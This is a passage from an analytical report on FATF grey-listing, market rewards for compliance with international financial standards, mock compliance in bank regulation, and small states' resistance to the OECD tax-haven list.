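Even the smaller figure is probably too high. By Kida and Paetzold's dates, the FATF listed 23 countries in February 2010, when its present process began, and many of them are in the sample. The window for those countries opens in spring 2009, when capital had barely started to return after the financial crisis. The regression controls for the crisis and for each calendar year, but if a country recovered late for its own reasons, the delay would still look like an effect of the listing. The paper also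 counts the "non-cooperative" countries of 2000 to 2006 as grey-listed, although the FATF threatened them with restrictions that a grey listing does not carry.

The unexplained item in a country's balance of payments, where hidden flows would show up, rose only slightly at the time of listing, so most of the fall in inflows seems to be real rather than a move to informal channels.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, applies similar methods to newer data. It covers 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, with quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 for capital flows and from 2010 to 2017 for payments between banks. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million a quarter for the same $40 billion economy. Capital inflows fell by about 2.5% in emerging and developing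 economies and 1.2% in advanced ones.

They also measured the sudden change in inflows when the FATF publishes the list, comparing the four quarters before with the four quarters after. Capital inflows dropped by 1.4% of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by 1.25%. As a check, they repeated the test 500 times as if countries had been listed at other FATF meetings. The drops at these false dates were close to zero, so the real drop is unlikely to be due to the timing of FATF meetings.

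When a country left the list, capital inflows rose by about 0.9% of quarterly GDP, roughly 60% of what it had lost on entry. Estimates of the recovery ranged from 40% to 70%. The comparison ends a year after the country's exit, so it can't establish whether the rest of the loss is permanent.

The study's weakest point is that its results depend on control variables. When Lagarda and Verastegui compare each country only with itself and with the world in the same quarter, the falls in banking and capital inflows are not significant. They become significant as more variables are added. The paper also reports 12,846 observations for capital inflows, although 86 countries over 100 quarters give at most 8,600. If the regression counted some quarters more than once, the results would look more precise than they are.

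### Payments, ratings and borrowing costs

In a 2016 study, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki counted payments instead of adding up their value. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, the study used monthly SWIFT data from 2004 to 2014 and found that a listed country received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, with no consistent change in the number it sent. The drop is consistent with correspondent banks giving up many small accounts, which reduces the number of payments proportionally more than their total value. Monthly figures also make it easier to match the drop to the listing date.

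There is much less evidence on what governments pay to borrow. After the FATF grey-listed Malta in June 2021, the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Maltese government debt but left the rating itself unchanged, and one case can't establish a general effect. The studies of capital flows measure how much money arrived, not what the borrower paid for it, so a country that replaced cheap foreign loans with the same amount of expensive ones would seem unharmed.

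A better measure would be the sovereign spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower such as Germany. Spreads move daily, so a researcher could see whether investors reacted on the day the FATF published its list.

If a listing leads to a downgrade that scares off investors, a regression that holds the rating constant leaves out that part of the harm. Kida and Paetzold limit this problem by using ratings from a year earlier. Some of Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates use current ratings and may understate the loss.

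### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it measures | Sample | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities | 10 listed countries, 2010–2015 | 14% lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, with her method | Cross-border bank liabilities | 47 listed countries, 2010–2015 | 3% lower, not significant |
| Collin, Cook and Soramäki | Number of payments received | Countries on SWIFT, 2004–2014 | 7% to 10% fewer |
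| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | 28 listed countries, 2000–2017 | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | 45 listed countries, 2000–2024 | Lower by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Some of the disagreement arises because bank liabilities are a stock built up over years, while capital inflows are the new money that arrives in one quarter. Suppose foreign banks have $5 billion tied up in a country, and a listing cuts new money by $170 million a quarter. The stock would be 3.4% smaller than otherwise after one quarter and 13.6% smaller after four, close to the 3% and 14% in the table. Kida and Paetzold's charts show inflows recovering soon after the initial fall, which fits a short interruption better than a full year of reduced inflows.

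Data frequency matters for the same reason. If inflows collapse for one quarter and then recover, an annual figure may hardly move. Several earlier studies that used annual data, including one of 126 countries by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, found little or no effect. But the use of annual data cannot be the whole explanation, because Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant effect in quarterly data either.

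The deepest disagreement is over control variables. Adding them can rule out more rival explanations, but it excludes countries that don't publish the figures. Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls to get countries back and the effect disappeared, while Lagarda and Verastegui found an effect after adding controls. The latter report that their estimates for foreign-exchange inflows tend to become significant in the smaller samples, which is worryingly similar to the fault in the original 14% estimate.

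Both results could be right if the lists hurt some countries much more than others. The countries with complete statistics are usually those with credit ratings and foreign investors, so they have more to lose. Lagarda and Verastegui find bigger losses in countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital. A listing would then hurt an emerging economy that depends on foreign investment more than it would hurt South Sudan, where investors have little left to withdraw. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running both methods on the same countries.

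The best available estimate for an emerging economy is a loss of 1% to 2.5% of quarterly GDP in the quarters around the listing, though this depends on the choice of controls. The larger figures of 14% and 7.6% should not be used to warn a finance minister. A different kind of data supports the finding that payments received fall, so a real drop in incoming money is more likely than not.

Claims about money leaving the country are much less certain. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows rose a few quarters before the listing and fell when it came. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital outflows rose around the listing, and their estimate of the total cost, about 1% of annual GDP, includes that rise.

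### Fear without harm

Case-Ruchala and Nance think governments reform because they believe the lists are costly, whether or not that is true. They call this belief a "rational myth", a term from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who wrote in 1977 about organisations that adopt procedures because they look rational, without checking whether they work. The FATF's long evaluations and technical ratings make its lists look precise. Officials assume that markets respond to the lists, so they pass the laws the FATF wants and get off the list. The next government to be listed takes this as proof that listing is costly.

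Policymakers routinely say in interviews that the fear of a FATF listing matters. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a blacklisting was like a gun to the head.

To find out why markets might not respond, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed a handful of compliance specialists, mostly from firms that sell customer-screening services to banks. The specialists said that banks screen against dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual customers, so a list of countries adds little information. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, publishes a questionnaire for checking correspondent accounts, and none of its more than 100 questions is about the FATF's lists.

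The interviews are useful but limited, and the questionnaire is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bank in New York can look up whether Kenya is on the grey list without asking a bank in Nairobi. Lagarda and Verastegui instead suppose that publication of the list makes banks' automated systems move a country into a higher risk class. In their payment data, banks in listed countries received money from a narrower range of foreign counterparties after the listing, which supports this hypothesis. But neither study had records of banks' decisions on individual accounts.

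Studies of listed countries could also find small losses even if the threat of listing worked exactly as the theory of market enforcement predicts. The governments with the most to lose have the strongest reason to reform during the observation period, so the countries that end up on the list may be those that foreign banks can hurt least. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that their design avoids this problem because it examines decisions by banks, not governments. But this solves only part of it, because banks can punish only countries whose governments have allowed them to be listed.

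To tell whether countries reform because a listing costs them money or because they believe it will, researchers would need to compare losses and reforms country by country. If actual losses drive reform, governments whose banks lose the most finance should reform fastest, and those whose banks lose none should ease off. If belief drives it, the speed of reform should depend on what bankers and ministers expect, and actual losses should make little difference.

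Countries listed more than once offer a better test, because they know what the last listing cost. Panama left the first blacklist after 12 months, the grey list in 2016 after 20 months, and the grey list again in 2023 after more than four years. The longer stays would fit with officials having learned that the country could withstand a listing, but Panama also had a harder task each time, because the FATF had started to demand results as well as laws.

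The FATF's referral tests provide natural experiments because a single rating can decide whether a country enters the listing process, as in the example of Tarova. Comparing countries just above and just below a threshold would be close to comparing like with like, but each round of evaluations yields only a few such pairs.

European law allows another comparison, because it required extra checks on grey-listed Monaco but not on grey-listed Bulgaria. If EU banks' payments to Monaco fell but their payments to Bulgaria did not, the cost would come more from the EU's legal duty than from the FATF's warning. The two economies are very different, so the test would need records from the same European banks for the months before and after each listing.

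## Whether investors and rating agencies reward compliance

The FATF uses its lists to threaten countries with losses. After the Asian crisis of 1997, the G7 governments and the IMF also promised a reward, telling emerging economies that foreigners would lend to them more cheaply if they adopted international standards. This was still only a hope in 2003, when Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command during the crisis, said that nothing would improve standards more than if countries that met them "were rewarded with lower borrowing costs" (quoted in Choi and Hashimoto 2017, *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms*).

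Markets were supposed to reward compliance with 12 standards that the Financial Stability Forum had singled out, including the Basel Core Principles and the FATF's Forty Recommendations. For that to happen, lenders have to know the standards, think them relevant to the risk of a loan, have reliable and recent information on who meets them, and use that information when they set prices. The Forum's *Report of the Follow-Up Group on Incentives to Foster Implementation of Standards* (2000) set out these four conditions and examined whether they held among more than 100 banks, fund managers and rating agencies in 11 jurisdictions.

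### What lenders said they looked at

Most of these firms knew few of the 12 standards. They knew the IMF's data standard and the international accounting standards best, followed by the Basel Core Principles. Few took compliance into account directly when they lent or invested. Many cared more about whether a country's courts worked or whether its government might stop them withdrawing their money. Some dealt only with banks so large that they expected the government to rescue them. One bank said it would lose a quarter of its business in emerging economies if it insisted on international accounting standards.

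Rating agencies paid more attention to standards than other firms did, but they were almost entirely unfamiliar with the reports in which the IMF and the World Bank assess compliance. They said they learned more from meeting supervisors in person. Several firms asked for a score from 1 to 10 and a ranking of countries. The Financial Stability Forum declined because it thought judging and pricing risk was the private sector's job. A year later, the Forum (2001) was still encouraging lenders to take more account of the standards.

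Most of the standards were only a few years old at the time, so lenders may have learned to use them since. Interviews by the political scientist Layna Mosley suggest that lenders would be more likely to use them for emerging economies. Her book *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003) reports that fund managers in London and Frankfurt judged rich countries by a few figures, such as inflation and the budget deficit. They looked at a much wider range of policies in emerging economies, where governments are more likely to default. Mosley's article *Attempting global standards* (2003) examines the IMF's data standard, which is the one economists have tested most.

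### What the IMF's data standard is worth

The IMF created the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) in 1996, after investors in Mexico had found out too late how few reserves the country had left. Subscribers promise to publish key economic figures in a set form. A system for countries with weaker statistics, the GDDS, followed in 1997. Its members at first only had to describe their methods and their plans for improvement, but since 2015 they have also had to publish the figures themselves, on a single web page.

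Economists measure the reward by how far a government's spread over US government bonds falls, usually in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Cady (2005), in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?*, compared new bonds that several governments issued before and after subscribing to the SDDS. Cady and Pellechio (2006), in *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives*, extended the comparison to 26 countries and to the GDDS.

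As with FATF listings, other changes at the same time can distort a before-and-after comparison of countries that joined the SDDS. The problem is serious because so many of them joined between 1996 and 1998. Moretti (2012) left the SDDS out of her study, *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, for that reason.

Choi and Hashimoto used bonds that investors were already trading, which gave them a price for every quarter. They found that spreads were 15% lower one year after a country joined either scheme, and that ordinary economic indicators did not predict when countries would join. When they moved the joining dates to a different year, the drop disappeared. Choi and Medina Cas (2017) later presented the result to a wider audience in an IMF blog post, *Transparency Pays*.

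In *Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency*, Gonzalez-Garcia (2022) tracked spreads for a year after countries joined, using data up to March 2020. De Resende and Loyola repeated the early studies with newer data in 2015 and found no significant improvement in countries' access to international markets.

| Study | What it covers | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Cady | New bonds, several emerging economies | SDDS: spreads almost 20% lower, or about 55 basis points |
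| Cady and Pellechio | New bonds, 26 countries | SDDS: 20% lower; GDDS: 8% lower |
| De Resende and Loyola | Earlier studies with updated data | No significant effect |
| Choi and Hashimoto | Traded bonds | 15% lower, both schemes combined |
| Gonzalez-Garcia | Traded bonds, up to 57 countries | SDDS: 10% to 14% lower; web page: 4% to 6% lower |

Take a government that owes $1 billion in foreign bonds and pays a spread of 3%. If Gonzalez-Garcia's highest estimate for the SDDS applied to all of that debt, it would save:

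14% × 3% × $1,000m = $4.2m a year

That would easily pay for better statistics, if the effect is real. The estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. Gonzalez-Garcia's simplest test compares average spreads in the 90 days before and after joining. The drop is borderline significant for the SDDS (p = 0.06) and not significant for the GDDS (p = 0.18). Most of the positive findings also come from IMF staff, and the two latest papers come from the department that manages the data standards. This does not make them wrong, but the contrary result deserves more weight than a single row in a table gives it.

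### Rewards for other standards

Tiffin, Mulder and Christofides (2003), in *The Link Between Adherence to International Standards of Good Practice*, studied a much broader set of standards. According to Moretti, they found large effects in half-yearly data on 24 emerging economies from 1992 to 2001. Accounting standards, property rights and subscription to the SDDS mattered most for spreads, while accounting standards and corruption mattered most for credit ratings. A government cannot achieve low corruption just by passing a law, as it can adopt an accounting standard, so investors were partly rewarding how a country was run.

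Moretti used monthly data on 18 emerging economies to compare countries that had published a standards report by the IMF and the World Bank with countries that had not, controlling for credit ratings and global conditions. Between 1999 and 2007, publishing the standards report lowered spreads by nearly 30 basis points, while publishing the IMF's yearly report on the economy made a negligible difference. An earlier study by Glennerster and Shin had found a large effect for the yearly reports, but Moretti thinks they overstated its statistical significance. A country's spread tends to be similar from one month to the next, so two consecutive months provide less evidence than two independent observations would.

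From 2008 to 2012, during and after the global financial crisis, publishing a report did not directly lower spreads, but it made them less sensitive to global shocks. The measure records only whether a government published a report, not what grades it received. Governments can keep embarrassing reports private, so some of the 30-basis-point reduction in spreads may be a reward for good results rather than for publication.

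### Bank supervision and Moody's ratings

*Banking on the principles* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008) tests whether banks get better ratings in countries that comply with the Basel Core Principles. It uses Moody's financial strength ratings, which grade a bank's own strength and exclude any help it might get from its government. Banks had better ratings in countries that complied with the principles on providing information, even after controlling for the quality of the country's institutions, the state of its economy and its government's rating. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect.

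Demirgüç-Kunt explains on a World Bank blog that the version of the principles then in force required banks to provide information by keeping records that gave the supervisor a true picture of their condition and by publishing accounts regularly. A rating analyst in New York would use those accounts directly, but would find it much harder to see whether a supervisor inspects banks properly.

A rating is an opinion, so the researchers also used a measure of actual risk called the Z-score:

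Z = (capital ÷ assets + average return on assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank with capital of 9% of its assets and an average return of 1% has a Z-score of 20 if its returns typically vary by half a percentage point. If they vary by two points, the score falls to 5, so a much less unusual bad year could wipe out its capital. The 2008 study got broadly similar results with Z-scores. But *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2012), which examined more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries, found no robust link between Z-scores and either overall compliance or compliance with particular principles.

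Both studies used compliance grades from assessors, who may have been too generous or may have visited years before the researchers measured the banks' risk. Either problem would hide a real effect. Still, the larger study gives rating agencies little reason to rate a bank higher because its supervisor had good grades.

### How the agencies count supervision

The three largest rating agencies all make their own judgement of supervision when they rate banks. S&P gives each country's banking system a score from 1 to 10 that sets the starting point for the ratings of banks there. Half of the assessment covers the economy and half the banking industry. One of the three parts of the industry half covers the rules, the regulator's track record, and governance and transparency. Adopting Basel III can improve the assessment of the rules, but a record of letting weak banks stay open will count against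 the country even if its rules are good.

Fitch scores banks' operating environment by starting from income per head and a measure of how risky the country is for business, then adjusting for other factors, including regulation. Moody's also starts from a profile of the country. A poor country with excellent supervisors can therefore still get a low score. Its banks also seldom get a higher rating than their government.

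The agencies don't take the Basel capital ratio at face value either. S&P calculates its own ratio with its own risk weights. Moody's replaces the zero weight on government bonds with one that depends on the government's credit rating, and counts the bonds of a government rated B in full. Under the final Basel III rules, the small bank in the earlier example had 6 of capital against risk-weighted assets of 43.5. Adding its 30 of government bonds in full gives:

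6 ÷ (43.5 + 30) = 8.2%, instead of 13.8%

A supervisor who keeps the zero weight to make local banks look strong will therefore not impress Moody's.

Supervision affects governments' own ratings less directly. Agencies mainly consider whether a government might have to rescue its banks. In Fitch's statistical model for governments, the World Bank's governance indicators, which cover matters such as corruption and the rule of law, carry the most weight, at just over a fifth. The model has no separate variable for adopting Basel III.

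### The rule or the policy behind it

Governments often adopt a standard during a wider reform, when a new finance minister is also cutting the deficit or cleaning up the banks, so investors may be responding to the minister rather than the standard. Choi and Hashimoto's checks make this explanation less likely for the data standards, but economic indicators may not change until long after investors have noticed a change of government.

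Before 2015, GDDS members had to publish little more than descriptions of their methods and plans, yet Cady and Pellechio found that members' spreads fell by 8%, and one of Gonzalez-Garcia's estimates is 14%. Investors could hardly have been reacting to better figures, so either they took joining as a sign of good intentions or something else was improving at the same time.

*The Adoption of Internationally Recognized Accounting Standards* (2009) found that companies' credit ratings followed their accounts more closely after the companies chose to adopt international or American accounting standards. When adoption was mandatory, the study found this effect only in countries with a stronger rule of law. Similarly, investors may learn less about a country from its adoption of a club's rules if the club presses every country to adopt them.

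### What an official should expect

Governments that borrow abroad and whose figures investors distrust have the most to gain from the data standard. Gonzalez-Garcia's results seem to support this. Among countries joining the SDDS, spreads fell by 30% to 40% within a year for those with weaker institutions but did not fall for those with the best institutions.

There is a puzzle in how the paper separates the two groups, however. It uses this formula, in which z is the number of standard deviations by which a country's governance score exceeds the average:

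weight = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3z))

According to the text, the weight is close to 1 for badly governed countries. But the formula gives a weight of 0.05 to a country one standard deviation below the average and 0.95 to a country one above it. This is most likely a misprint. If the calculation used this formula, though, the large gains went to well-governed countries, so officials should not quote the 30% to 40% figure until someone has checked the calculation.

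The likely reward is smaller for poorer countries. A World Bank working paper, *Assessing the returns on investment in data openness and transparency*, estimates that sub-Saharan African countries could have cut their spreads by up to 14.5 basis points in 2018 by being as open with data as the best upper-middle-income countries. Their external debt burden would have fallen by about $405 million, or 0.02% of GDP. A country that sells no bonds abroad would save nothing on spreads.

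Very little of this evidence concerns the Basel capital rules. None of these studies measures whether a country borrows more cheaply after adopting Basel III, and most of the research on the other standards uses data from before 2013. Poorer countries still adopt the rules partly in the hope of a reward, as the conference paper *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) also argues.

Finance ministers cannot count on Basel III adoption to make borrowing cheaper. Foreign supervisors and correspondent banks are more likely than investors and rating agencies to respond to the rules themselves. To reassure investors and rating agencies, a country would do better to start with reliable bank financial statements and a supervisor who acts on them. It can require both while still using Basel I capital rules.

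## Whether compliance on paper changes practice

Investors and rating agencies have good reason to look beyond the rules a country has adopted, because a government can pass a rule without enforcing it. The political scientist Andrew Walter calls this "mock" compliance in *Governing Finance*, his book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

### Why governments pretend

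After the crisis, the IMF and foreign investors pressed these governments to adopt Western standards for bank supervision, accounting and company management. Local banks held many loans that borrowers could not repay, so strictly enforcing the capital rules would have forced governments to close banks or rescue them with public money. Governments satisfied the IMF and investors by adopting the rules, and kept the banks open by enforcing them loosely.

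Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, predicts whether governments will comply with a standard in practice from how much it costs local firms and how hard it is for outsiders to check. The IMF's data standard costs firms little and is easy to check, and eight of the ten largest East Asian economies had subscribed by the end of 2003. International accounting standards are costly for firms and hard to check, and none of the ten had fully adopted them. Bank capital rules are also costly and hard to check, but foreign pressure to adopt them was much stronger, so governments adopted them on paper.

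Compliance can fail at four points.

| Who fails to comply | What happens |
|---|---|
| Parliament | The government promises a law, but legislators do not pass it |
| Government | The law is in force, but ministers spare the banks, for example by letting an insolvent one stay open |
| Supervisor | Officials lack staff or skills, take bribes or obstruct the rule |
| Banks and companies | They evade the rule, and nobody punishes them |

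Outsiders often cannot tell the last three apart, and a government that wants leniency can blame its officials.

One sign of mock compliance is an official figure that independent analysts don't believe. In early 2002 Indonesia's main banks reported an average capital ratio of 19.3%, compared with 12.4% in the United States. Moody's gave Indonesian banks its lowest grade for financial strength, E, and American banks a B. Moody's grades reflect more than capital, so the mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove mock compliance.

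Another sign is a loose definition behind a strict-looking number. More than half of the core capital of Japan's major banks consisted of expected future tax savings, which are worth something only if a bank makes profits. The definition of a bad loan matters just as much. Take a bank with 13 of capital and 100 of loans that all count in full. Its supervisor classes 4 of the loans as bad, and the bank has set aside half of that. If a stricter supervisor classed 20 as bad, the bank would have to set aside another 8:

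(13 − 8) ÷ (100 − 8) = 5.4%, instead of 13%

The IMF and the World Bank are poorly placed to judge whether countries comply in practice, because announcing that a country's banks were short of capital could start a bank run and damage their relations with the government. Leniency can also be sensible. The American limit on counting future tax savings as capital would, on its own, probably have forced Japan to close, nationalise or recapitalise most of its important banks. But South Korea let its banks rebuild their profits through credit-card lending, which left them with new bad loans.

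*Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* (Carney, 2011) found that, more than a decade after the crisis, companies and officials still generally pretended to comply with international rules on how companies are run.

### Asking for an anonymous company

The FATF's standards require firms that set up companies for clients to find out who the clients are. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out that governments can pass that rule quickly, but the firms have to carry it out. In 2011 and 2012, the three researchers and their assistants tested the firms by posing as 21 fictitious people and sending thousands of emails asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace.

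The journal article on the experiment covers 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States, according to International Law Reporter (2015). The researchers randomly assigned each firm one version of the email. The basic version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, and the others had a different sender or an extra sentence.

| What the email added | What the firms did |
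|---|---|
| A reference to the international rules | No more likely to ask for identification |
| An offer to pay extra | Less likely to ask for identification |
| A sender who looked like a corrupt official's agent | Replied less often, and asked for identification less often |
| A sender who looked like a terrorist financier | Offered fewer anonymous companies, but also asked for identification less often |
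| A mention of the US tax authority | Offered fewer anonymous companies, but also asked for identification less often |

The last two results, which the researchers summarise on the American Journal of Political Science's website, can both be true because the researchers counted all the firms they emailed, including those that never replied. A firm that ignores a suspicious email neither offers an anonymous company nor asks for a passport.

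Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that an untraceable company was three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. Firms in poor countries also often complied better than those in rich ones.

The tax havens' record is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can change what firms do. Several havens had been on the FATF's first blacklist, and many went on to license and inspect the firms that form companies. American states mostly did neither. The pressure may not be the whole explanation, since haven firms depend on foreign clients and may have checked them anyway to protect that business. The emails were also only first enquiries, so some firms that asked for no documents might have required them before completing a sale.

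### Laws and results in the FATF's ratings

The FATF (2022) report on its fourth round of evaluations combines the ratings of 120 jurisdictions. In the table, "adequate" means one of the top two grades, for laws or for results.

| | Adequate laws | Adequate results |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| Rules on who owns companies, all 120 | 52% | 9% |

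The first three rows are averages over all the ratings and do not mean that 76% of countries have adequate laws in every area. In 2012 the figure for laws was 36%, so the evaluations have coincided with a great deal of legislation. But only 9% of jurisdictions were prosecuting money laundering adequately, and 97% fell short on prevention by banks and other private firms. The FATF blamed a "tick box" approach.

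Part of the gap comes from how the FATF built the figures. When countries fixed their laws after an evaluation, it updated the ratings for laws but left the ratings for results unchanged. On Recommendation 1, which covers risk assessment, such updates raised the share of countries with adequate laws from about half to 75%. Some countries' results have presumably improved too, but the 21% doesn't include those improvements. The gap is too wide for timing to explain all of it, though. Nearly all countries had good laws on bank secrecy, while hardly any had good prevention.

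David Lewis, a former head of the FATF's secretariat, praised the report for its honesty rather than its results. He wrote in AML Intelligence (2022) that staff had done the underlying stocktake in their own time. That is a surprisingly low priority to give to measuring results after more than 30 years of setting standards.

The poorest countries get the worst ratings for results. The 2022 figures imply that, across regional-body members as a whole, 86% of these ratings were in the bottom two grades, low or moderate. In the least developed countries, 84% were low, according to an October 2026 figure from The Tribune. Mock compliance may explain some of this, but so may a lack of money to pay investigators.

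### How much criminal money the rules stop

A country could get good ratings and still stop very little criminal money. In 2020 Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated that authorities recover roughly $3 billion of the $3 trillion or so that criminals make each year:

$3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1%

He also estimated that banks and other firms spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover. In 2011, the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seize about 0.2% of laundered money. The FATF itself acknowledges that countries recover only a tiny fraction of criminal assets, and in October 2025 it adopted new guidance on asset recovery for that reason.

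In a 2018 article, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued that hardly anyone had properly evaluated whether anti-money-laundering controls reduce crime, and that the mutual evaluations made little systematic use of data. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the effect of the rules on that amount can't be measured.

Even large errors in the data, however, would not change the finding that governments confiscate very little of the proceeds of crime. If they recovered three times as much as Pol estimates, and the proceeds were a third as large, the share recovered would still be only 0.9%.

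Missing data are a much bigger problem for measuring deterrence. Suppose the controls doubled what professional launderers charge, from 5% to 10%, on $1 trillion a year. Criminals would pay an extra $50 billion, and none of it would appear in seizure statistics. Some people would also give up crimes that were no longer profitable. Financial reports help police with ordinary cases too. Canada's federal police used them in 94% of cases involving laundering or possession of criminal property, according to an evaluation reported in The Tribune's *Canada must step up prosecution of complex money laundering cases* (2026). The evaluation also found that Canada struggles to prosecute complex laundering, and the 94% figure doesn't measure how many cases would have failed without the reports.

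The evidence therefore supports the claim that the regime takes very little money from criminals, but not the stronger claim that it has no effect on them. Defenders who rely on deterrence still need evidence for it, and tracking what launderers charge before and after a reform would be a good start.

### Governments that use the rules against charities

A rule can also change practice in ways its drafters did not want. Recommendation 8 asks countries to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorists, and some governments have cited it when acting against critics.

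- In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law that it presented as a response to its FATF evaluation. The law let the interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. The FATF put Türkiye on the grey list the next year anyway, and told it not to disrupt legitimate charities.
- That same month, weeks before an election, Uganda froze the bank accounts of several civic groups on suspicion of terrorist financing. It released them after the vote.
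- Nicaragua closed well over a thousand organisations in 2022, partly for breaking reporting rules against money laundering. In June the FATF publicly voiced concern that the country was misapplying its standards. It removed Nicaragua from the grey list that October.

These governments might have gone after their opponents even without the FATF. But the standard gave them a respectable reason to do so, and made it harder to object for foreign governments that had demanded tougher laws.

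The FATF stopped describing charities as "particularly vulnerable" in 2016, but the problem continued. In 2023 it rewrote Recommendation 8 to make clear that countries should apply measures only to the non-profits they have identified as at risk, and that these measures should be focused and proportionate. The 2022 report had shown the need for this change, finding that 59% of FATF members and 81% of other countries did not supervise charities according to risk.

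The FATF has since protected aid more directly. In June 2026 it added exceptions for humanitarian assistance to Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorists' assets, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). In its October statement on Myanmar, it asked that extra checks not disrupt aid, legitimate non-profit work or remittances, according to the National Law Review (2026).

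Governments still risk more by being too soft on terrorist financing than by suppressing charities. A government that is too soft can fail two of the six core Recommendations that count towards a referral. One that suppresses its charities risks a poor grade on Recommendation 8, which is not among the six, and perhaps on one of the 11 outcomes. The FATF's concern over Nicaragua therefore had few consequences for the country.

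### A checklist, applied to Thailand

The six questions below distinguish real compliance from mock compliance. Thailand is a useful case because it belongs to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF, and Walter documented its bank capital rules in detail. The answers for Thailand cover 1997 to early 2004.

| Question | Thailand's bank capital rules |
|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | Yes. The main banks reported an average ratio of 13.1% in early 2002. |
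| Have officials loosened the definitions behind it? | Yes. A renegotiated bad loan could count as good after three months of payments, and from April 2000 some counted as good at once. The United States required six months. |
| Does an outsider get the same answer? | No. Moody's graded the banks D-. Under Singapore's rules, one Thai bank had about five times as many bad loans and was technically insolvent. |
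| Do solved cases stay solved? | Often not. Many renegotiated loans went bad again. |
| Could the country afford to enforce the rule? | Hardly. Banks would have needed large injections of public money. |
| Does it let outsiders assess it and publish the result? | No. It had published no IMF or World Bank standards report by February 2004. |

Thailand had adopted the rule but was not fully applying it. The third and fourth questions provide the strongest evidence because a ministry cannot easily fake the answers. The Singapore comparison covers only one bank, but that bank's parent had to publish the figures under another country's law, and the parent had no reason to make its subsidiary look worse. The last question provides the weakest evidence because Singapore had not published a report either, and its banks were among the soundest in the region.

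The same questions can be asked about money-laundering rules, but the evidence is different. To answer the third, a researcher can pose as a customer, as the shell-company team did. Repeating the test after a law changes is better still. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, combine repeated rounds of the emails with a record of how countries' rules changed from 1990 to 2015.

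Countries with bad results can improve. By 2019 IMF assessors considered Thailand's bank supervision strong. Its banks had recovered by then, so enforcing the rules was far easier than it had been in 2002.

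## How small states resisted the OECD tax-haven blacklist

Some governments have resisted standards openly rather than through mock compliance. In June 2000 the OECD threatened 35 tax havens, many of them small islands, with sanctions, but it never imposed them and dropped some of its demands. By contrast, every government on the FATF's first blacklist, also published in June 2000, eventually changed its laws.

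### The list of 35

Suppose a dentist in Munich keeps €1 million in a Caribbean bank and earns €40,000 a year in interest. At a tax rate of 25%, the dentist owes Germany €10,000 a year, but can keep that money if the bank tells nobody in Germany. OECD governments also lost tax when companies moved their finance or insurance business to places that hardly taxed it.

In May 1996 ministers from OECD countries asked the organisation for measures against "harmful tax competition". Its 1998 report defined a tax haven as a place that taxes income from mobile business, such as banking, lightly or not at all and has at least one of three other features:

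1. It does not effectively exchange information with foreign tax authorities.
2. Its rules or their application are not transparent.
3. It lets foreigners set up companies that do no real business there.

Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members with large private-banking industries, abstained when the others approved the report.

A forum of OECD members reviewed 47 places. Six did not meet the OECD's definition of a tax haven. Six more, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, promised reforms in advance, and in return the OECD left them off its list. The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) listed the other 35. None was an OECD member in its own right, though several were dependencies of members, such as Jersey and the US Virgin Islands.

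The OECD also looked at its own members, but on easier terms.

| | OECD members | The 35 tax havens |
|---|---|---|
| What the OECD criticised | 47 tax schemes, as "potentially harmful" | The whole country or territory |
| Who did the review | Each member reviewed itself, then the others checked | A forum of OECD members |
| When sanctions could start | April 2003 | 31 July 2001 |

Havens that had not promised by July 2001 to end their harmful practices would go on a second list, of "uncooperative" places. OECD members could then refuse tax deductions for payments to them, impose taxes on money sent there, cancel tax treaties and reconsider non-essential aid. Each member would choose its own measures and apply them under its own law, so the strength of the threat depended on the members' willingness to act.

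### How the havens fought back

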